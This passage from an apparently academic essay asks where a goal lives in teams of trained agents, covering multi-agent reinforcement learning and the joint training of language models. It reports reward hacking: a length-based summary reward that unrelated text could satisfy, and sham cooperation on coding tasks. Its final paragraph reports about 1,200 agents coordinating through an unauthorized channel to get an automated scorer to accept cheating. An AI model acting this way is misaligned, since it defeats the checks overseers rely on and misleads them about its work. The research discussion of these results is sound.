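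Schroeder de Witt (2021), in *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presents a learning method called MACKRL that comes closer. Agents with overlapping fields of view can recognize each other and so have some knowledge in common. Groups of agents follow a joint policy based on that knowledge and fall back on independent policies when it isn't informative enough. Even these agents share a policy only some of the time, and sharing one does not mean that each agent has a copy of the payoffs.

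An experimenter could test whether each agent has a copy of the goal or only its share of an answer by giving both agents a new payoff table before they play. Agents that do the coordinator's calculation would immediately change which buttons they press. Ordinary trained actors would press the same buttons as before because they have no input for the table.

### What different interventions would show

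Unless the no-single-place view predicts something that the other views don't, it is just a way to avoid answering the question. The table compares the views' predictions for a team of frozen members that never receive the reward. It omits frame-dependence because that view yields no prediction until someone chooses a frame.

| Intervention | The members have the goal | Training has the goal | The joint behaviour has the goal | Several parts share the work |
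|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reward and retrain | Members learn to serve the new reward | Training moves the team toward the new reward | The team pursues a new outcome | The team changes if the update rule can find a better policy |
| Change the reward without retraining | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Delete the critic after training | No change | No change | No change | No change |
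| Alter one member | The others compensate for problems they can observe | The others recover from problems like those in training | The others reach the outcome by different means | That member's work goes undone unless another member can do it |
| Alter the environment during play | Members respond to changes they can observe | The team copes with changes like those in training | The team reaches the same outcome by another route | The response depends on which parts receive information about the change |

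The first three interventions can't show which view is right. Deleting the critic does rule out the extreme position that a team stops pursuing its outcome as soon as it loses any part that helped create the goal, since Zeng and colleagues' drones flew without their critic.

Altering one member is more informative, but the results are mixed. A two-button agent does not respond when its partner is faulty, whereas two drones compensated for a third. The StarCraft teams needed practice against the interaction-breaking attack, which favours the training column. However, teams with that practice also coped well with disabled units, which they had not encountered in training.

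The last column seems to fit all these results, which is a weakness because an observer can decide after the fact which members were able to do each other's work. To make the claim checkable, the observer has to specify the division of work before seeing the results. This is possible for the navigation crew. The plotter should catch a wrong bearing that enlarges the triangle, but should miss a set of wrong bearings that happens to produce a small triangle. Only another check, such as radar, should reveal those errors.

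The same can be done for the drones. If the target input specifies where the load should go and the weights determine how to get it there, then moving the target should redirect the load without retraining. Changing the reward should have no effect. Reversing one drone's controls should make it push the wrong way, unless its policy can learn from the result. Any of these predictions could turn out to be false.

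Evidence could also count against the general claim. Suppose a team's members all read the payoffs from one shared table and do the coordinator's calculation. An engineer could then redirect the whole team immediately by editing only the table, and we could reasonably say that the team's goal is in the table. The drones' target input is fairly close to such a table, since an operator can redirect all three drones by changing it, but it contains only the destination.

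### Whether one part matters most

The parts that share the work can contribute unequally. A trained team's frozen policies are far more useful than its payoff table for predicting what it will do. Responsibility can also rest mainly with one person when many contribute. Seifert and Hutchins describe a conning officer who is responsible for the ship's movement but whose decisions depend on the navigation team's calculations. An opponent can say that the most important part has the goal and that the rest only helps.

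The defender's best reply is that the most important part depends on the question. In the game with lamps, a team may learn to press button 1 instead of the lit button. An observer should examine the policies to predict the team's next move. An engineer who wants to prevent the mistake in the next version should add training rounds in which the lit lamp moves. Whoever approved the training conditions is probably responsible for the mistake, since the payoff table was correct.

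This reply is convincing against anyone who wants one answer for every purpose, but less so when someone asks a specific question. An investigator who asks why a drone dropped its load needs to know which sensor, policy or training condition was at fault, and "the goal was distributed" would not help.

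## Teams of language models trained together

The actors in the two-button game have no input for their payoff table, so the only way to give them a new goal is to retrain them. In a team of language models, each member's prompt can state the team's goal by including the payoffs and an instruction to earn as much as possible for the team. However, it is hard to tell whether those words explain what the team does.

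Language models can also adapt within a conversation while their weights stay the same, like the frozen pair that tried each button once. Team members are often copies of one model. *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which presents a training method for teams of language models, calls this a "role-sharing" policy. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that a different standard of rationality may suit agents that interact with copies of themselves. In the two-button game, a model that expects its copy to reason exactly as it does has only two outcomes to compare, both pressing 0 or both pressing 1, so it presses 1.

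Finally, the members bring dispositions from earlier training unrelated to the team. Two language models with the payoff table in their prompts would probably both press 1 before any team training. If so, the team reward would not explain why they do it.

### Comparing several attempts at one task

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small teams with a method they call MAGRPO. It adapts group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train a single language model, which replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. For a task with one turn, MAGRPO works as follows:

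1. Each member writes G responses to its own prompt, without access to the other members' responses.
2. The algorithm combines the members' first responses into one joint answer, their second responses into another, and so on.
3. A reward function gives each joint answer g a single score, R(g).
4. The advantage of each joint answer is its score minus the group's average: A(g) = R(g) − (1/G) · Σ R.
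5. The algorithm moves each member's parameters along A(g) · ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where aᵢ is the member's response in joint answer g and hᵢ is its own history.

Only the reward and the comparison are centralized. No network receives the whole team's information, and when the team is in use, each member has only its own prompt and history.

Comparing each score with its group's average does not help the two-button actors. At p = q = 0.2 with groups of four, the average update is −0.048, three quarters of the −0.064 found with either kind of critic. The factor is 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, because each score is included in the average it is compared with. About 85% of groups contain no round in which both agents press 1. If every round in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are 0, so this training would not change two models that already press 1 every time.

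In one experiment, two models with 1.7 billion parameters each summarized Reddit posts, one briefly and the other in detail. Training raised their return from 23.2% to 94.5% of the maximum. A single untrained model with 4 billion parameters reached 36.7% and took 6.6 seconds per post, while the team took 2.1 seconds.

The reward was based on the lengths of the two summaries, the overlap between their vocabularies, and the number of transition words. As Liu and colleagues describe them, none of these measures compares a summary with the post. The models had instructions to summarize, but two texts about something else could have scored just as high. Most of the improvement was in the length score, which rose from 25.9% to 98.7%. The low score before training and the high score after it are therefore both poor evidence of whether the models were trying to summarize. Liu and colleagues acknowledge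 that these metrics are simple stand-ins for a better reward.

If the trained models still write faithful summaries, that tendency probably comes from their earlier training and the prompt. MAGRPO does not protect it, because Liu and colleagues set the usual penalty for departing from the original model to zero. *DecArena* (2026), which evaluates large decentralized teams, describes a similar training method that keeps such a penalty. That method's reward also counts efficiency only when the team succeeds, so a team has less to gain from sacrificing the task for speed.

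A second experiment used a reward closer to the task. Two 3-billion-parameter models wrote a Python function together, one supplying a helper function and the other the main function. They earned rewards for defining both functions, writing valid syntax and passing tests, plus a bonus if the main function used the helper. The table shows results on problems that Liu and colleagues chose because the work can be divided.

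| Team or model | Tests passed | Cooperation score |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models, working in parallel | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Two trained models, one turn | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| Two trained models, several turns with error reports | 75.0% | 86.3% |
| One untrained model with 7 billion parameters | 63.4% | – |
| The same single model after training | 66.7% | – |

The team trained for one turn passed 61.6% of tests on a standard set of problems, slightly fewer than the untrained single model's 64.8%. Some of the problems were too simple to divide, and these also encouraged sham cooperation, in which the main function merely wraps the helper.

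Nobody told the models how to divide the work. In some solutions, the helper function did the central calculation and the main function added a backup. In others, the main function split the problem and left part of it to the helper. Since the main model could not see its partner's code, its code depended on a guess about what the helper would do. These solutions may depend on conventions like those that fail in cross-play.

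### Who gets the credit

MAGRPO gives every member the same advantage. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a common variant that also divides this advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores and applies the result to every output of every agent. *SRPO* (2026) argues that the team's final outcome can give misleading signals about individual responses. In the two-button game, when agent 1 presses 1 and agent 2 presses 0, the reward of 0 counts against both choices, even though agent 1 did its part of the best plan.

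Researchers have proposed opposite remedies. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates each agent's own contribution to the joint reward, much as COMA does. SRPO instead treats the outputs that together produce the next state as one action, with a shared advantage and a single limit on their combined change in probability. The combined limit matters because if two members each make a response 15% more likely, the pair of responses becomes about 32% more likely, which exceeds a 20% limit that neither member reaches alone.

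SRPO's update thus treats the team as one decision-maker, while the counterfactual method treats it as several contributors. Both methods start from the same team reward, and either could produce a pair that always presses 1, so this difference is not evidence that one resulting team has a goal and the other doesn't.

### A critic with every member's history

The number of responses MAGRPO needs grows quickly in longer conversations, because every joint answer leads to a new situation that needs its own group of answers. With two models and four turns, groups of two require 60 responses per episode and groups of four require 680. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns to critics, which need only eight responses for such an episode.

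CoLLM-CC and CoLLM-DC are two versions of a method for training a team of language models, and they differ in their critics. CoLLM-CC uses a centralized critic, a language model adapted to output a value, which takes all the members' histories as input. Its temporal-difference error updates every actor, as in the actor-critic methods described earlier. CoLLM-DC gives each member a local critic instead. Neither version needs its critics after training, when each member has only a private record of its own prompts and responses.

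The tasks included building in the game Minecraft. Two models, each with different materials, had four turns to build a row of letters or a house, and spiders attacked them while they built the house. The table gives averages over five runs. For the building tasks, it shows how much the finished structure overlapped with the plan.

| Task | MAGRPO | Local critics | Centralized critic |
|---|---|---|---|
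| Summaries (score) | 93.5% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Article introductions (score) | 93.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Code (pass rate) | 74.3% | 59.1% | 75.2% |
| Letters (overlap) | 50.6% | 44.6% | 68.5% |
| House (overlap) | 50.9% | 46.8% | 52.7% |

The three methods did about equally well on short writing tasks. On code, MAGRPO nearly matched the centralized critic but needed about 5,000 training steps to converge, compared with 2,000 for the centralized critic. The local critics did not converge on the building tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the other member's changing behaviour, which a local critic cannot observe.

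This supports a centralized critic more strongly than most of the earlier experiments did. It doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues' equality theorem, because these local critics had not finished learning. The comparison even slightly favored the local critics, because they also received information about the team's progress that local critics usually lack.

The members of these teams receive more information about the outcome than the two-button agents do. In Minecraft, a simulated player gave instructions about the unfinished building after each turn, and in the coding task the models received error reports. A frozen member could use this feedback to correct the team's work without the critic or the reward.

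Sometimes the designer can't write down a suitable reward. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained teams on comparisons made by people or by AI systems. They either trained a separate model to learn a reward from the comparisons or used the comparisons to adjust the team members directly. The learned reward usually worked better, and results approached those of training with a fixed, well-defined reward. In such a team, the designer's goal exists only as the judgements and whatever the models have learned from them.

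### Training only the coordinator

Some developers train only a coordinating model, or orchestrator, which divides a task among helpers and combines their results. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the helpers stay frozen and count as part of the environment. The orchestrator's training rewards good performance and complete, workable plans, and penalizes cost.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) specifies a similar system, in which an orchestrator has the user's goal and gives each helper a subgoal, selected background information, a set of tools and a budget. Each helper returns a result. Because the orchestrator gathers these results while the team works, execution is partly centralized and the design is not strictly CTDE.

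The largest example in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, is Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its orchestrator can start up to 100 helpers and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. The training reward is

r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

so it includes terms for parallel work and for finishing, as well as for performance. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ during training, and used a separate measure to distinguish real parallel progress from padding. The helpers were frozen at first, but a later stage trained the system jointly. The company has not published the full algorithm, which makes these claims hard to check.

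A goal is easier to locate in a team led by an orchestrator. Suppose an orchestrator has the two-button payoff table and tells each of two helpers to press 1. The helpers need no information about the payoffs. If someone swaps the payoffs in the table, a competent orchestrator tells both helpers to press 0, and they obey. Removing the orchestrator would leave the helpers with their last instructions and no way to revise them, whereas removing the critic from a finished CTDE team changes nothing. This favours attributing the team's goal to the orchestrator, at least while the helpers only do what they are told.

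### Testing whether a group is integrated

Without an orchestrator, it is harder to say whether several models form a unit. Riedl (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using groups with no team training. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

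Identical strategies work badly here. If the target is 100 and all ten agents guess 20, the total is 200. If they all then drop to 5, the total is 50, and the group keeps overcorrecting. The group does better if some agents make large adjustments while others keep their guesses the same.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the rules. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, occupation, personality and values. The third prompt kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

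To distinguish an integrated group from a collection of individuals, Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that several agents provide together but not separately. For example, if two agents choose their buttons with coin tosses, one agent's button gives no information about whether the buttons match, but the two buttons together settle it. Riedl applied this idea across time, asking how well the current guesses predict later ones. One of his measures is

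S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's total error, Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of the individual guesses' separate contributions does.

Other measures test pairs and trios of agents. Riedl also compared the results with data in which he had shuffled the agents' identities or shifted their guesses in time. In addition, he tested whether agents settled into consistently different roles.

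| Result | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical value of S | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Information that trios give about the group's next error | About 0 | About 0 | Clearly positive |
| Differences between agents' roles | Least | More | Most |
| Success rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

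Riedl concludes that the last prompt turned the agents into an integrated, goal-directed unit. Trios in those groups gave no more information than their best pair did, so the integration seems to come from agents aligning with the same feedback rather than from more complex arrangements. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor shared information predicted success on its own, but the two together did.

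Riedl's evidence for synergy is convincing only when results are combined over hundreds of groups. For S, about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance in a well-calibrated test, so the test can't reliably identify a particular group as integrated. The study also used only one task. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while a small one mostly failed to stop overshooting.

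*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this study to argue that claims that a team is more than the sum of its parts need such tests. That seems right for claims about integration, but integration is different from having a goal. The two-button pair that always presses 1 scores zero on every measure of mutual information, because its behaviour never varies, yet it always gets the best payoff. Conversely, Riedl's last prompt made groups more integrated but not significantly more successful.

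### Stated goals and the causes of behaviour

Riedl's agents all received the same rules and the same aim, but their joint behaviour varied with the rest of the prompt. Stating a goal therefore doesn't determine how a team pursues it, though it does give every member a candidate representation of how things should be, which List's definition of an agent requires and the two-button actors lack.

A team member can also repeat the team's goal without being guided by it. One of Riedl's agents explained its guess with the words "In my experience (whether it's corraling cattle or wrangling numbers)". The agent had never handled cattle, so that phrase came from its persona and cannot describe how it learned to guess. A statement like "I am pressing 1 because it is best for the team" could be just as unreliable.

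As with the imaginary coordinator, changing the payoff table is a better test. Suppose two models have trained on many rounds in which they always got the highest payoff when both pressed 1, and an experimenter then swaps the payoffs in the prompt and in the game. If the models keep pressing 1 while writing that they want the highest payoff, training has left them with a habit that their stated goal doesn't control. The experimenter should also try tables that never occurred in training, because the models could have memorized a response to each table they trained on.

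If the pair passed, that would be good evidence that the models themselves have the team's goal, but they might have it only because they were told to pursue it. If they would work just as hard for the lowest payoff when told to, their lasting disposition is to follow instructions, and the particular goal comes from whoever writes the prompt.

Sometimes no prompt states the group's aim. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 report by Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, on about 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unauthorized channel. The investigators had to infer the group's aim from its members' actions and reasoning, and concluded that much of the joint effort went into getting an automated scorer to accept cheating. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,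 METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" drive such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.
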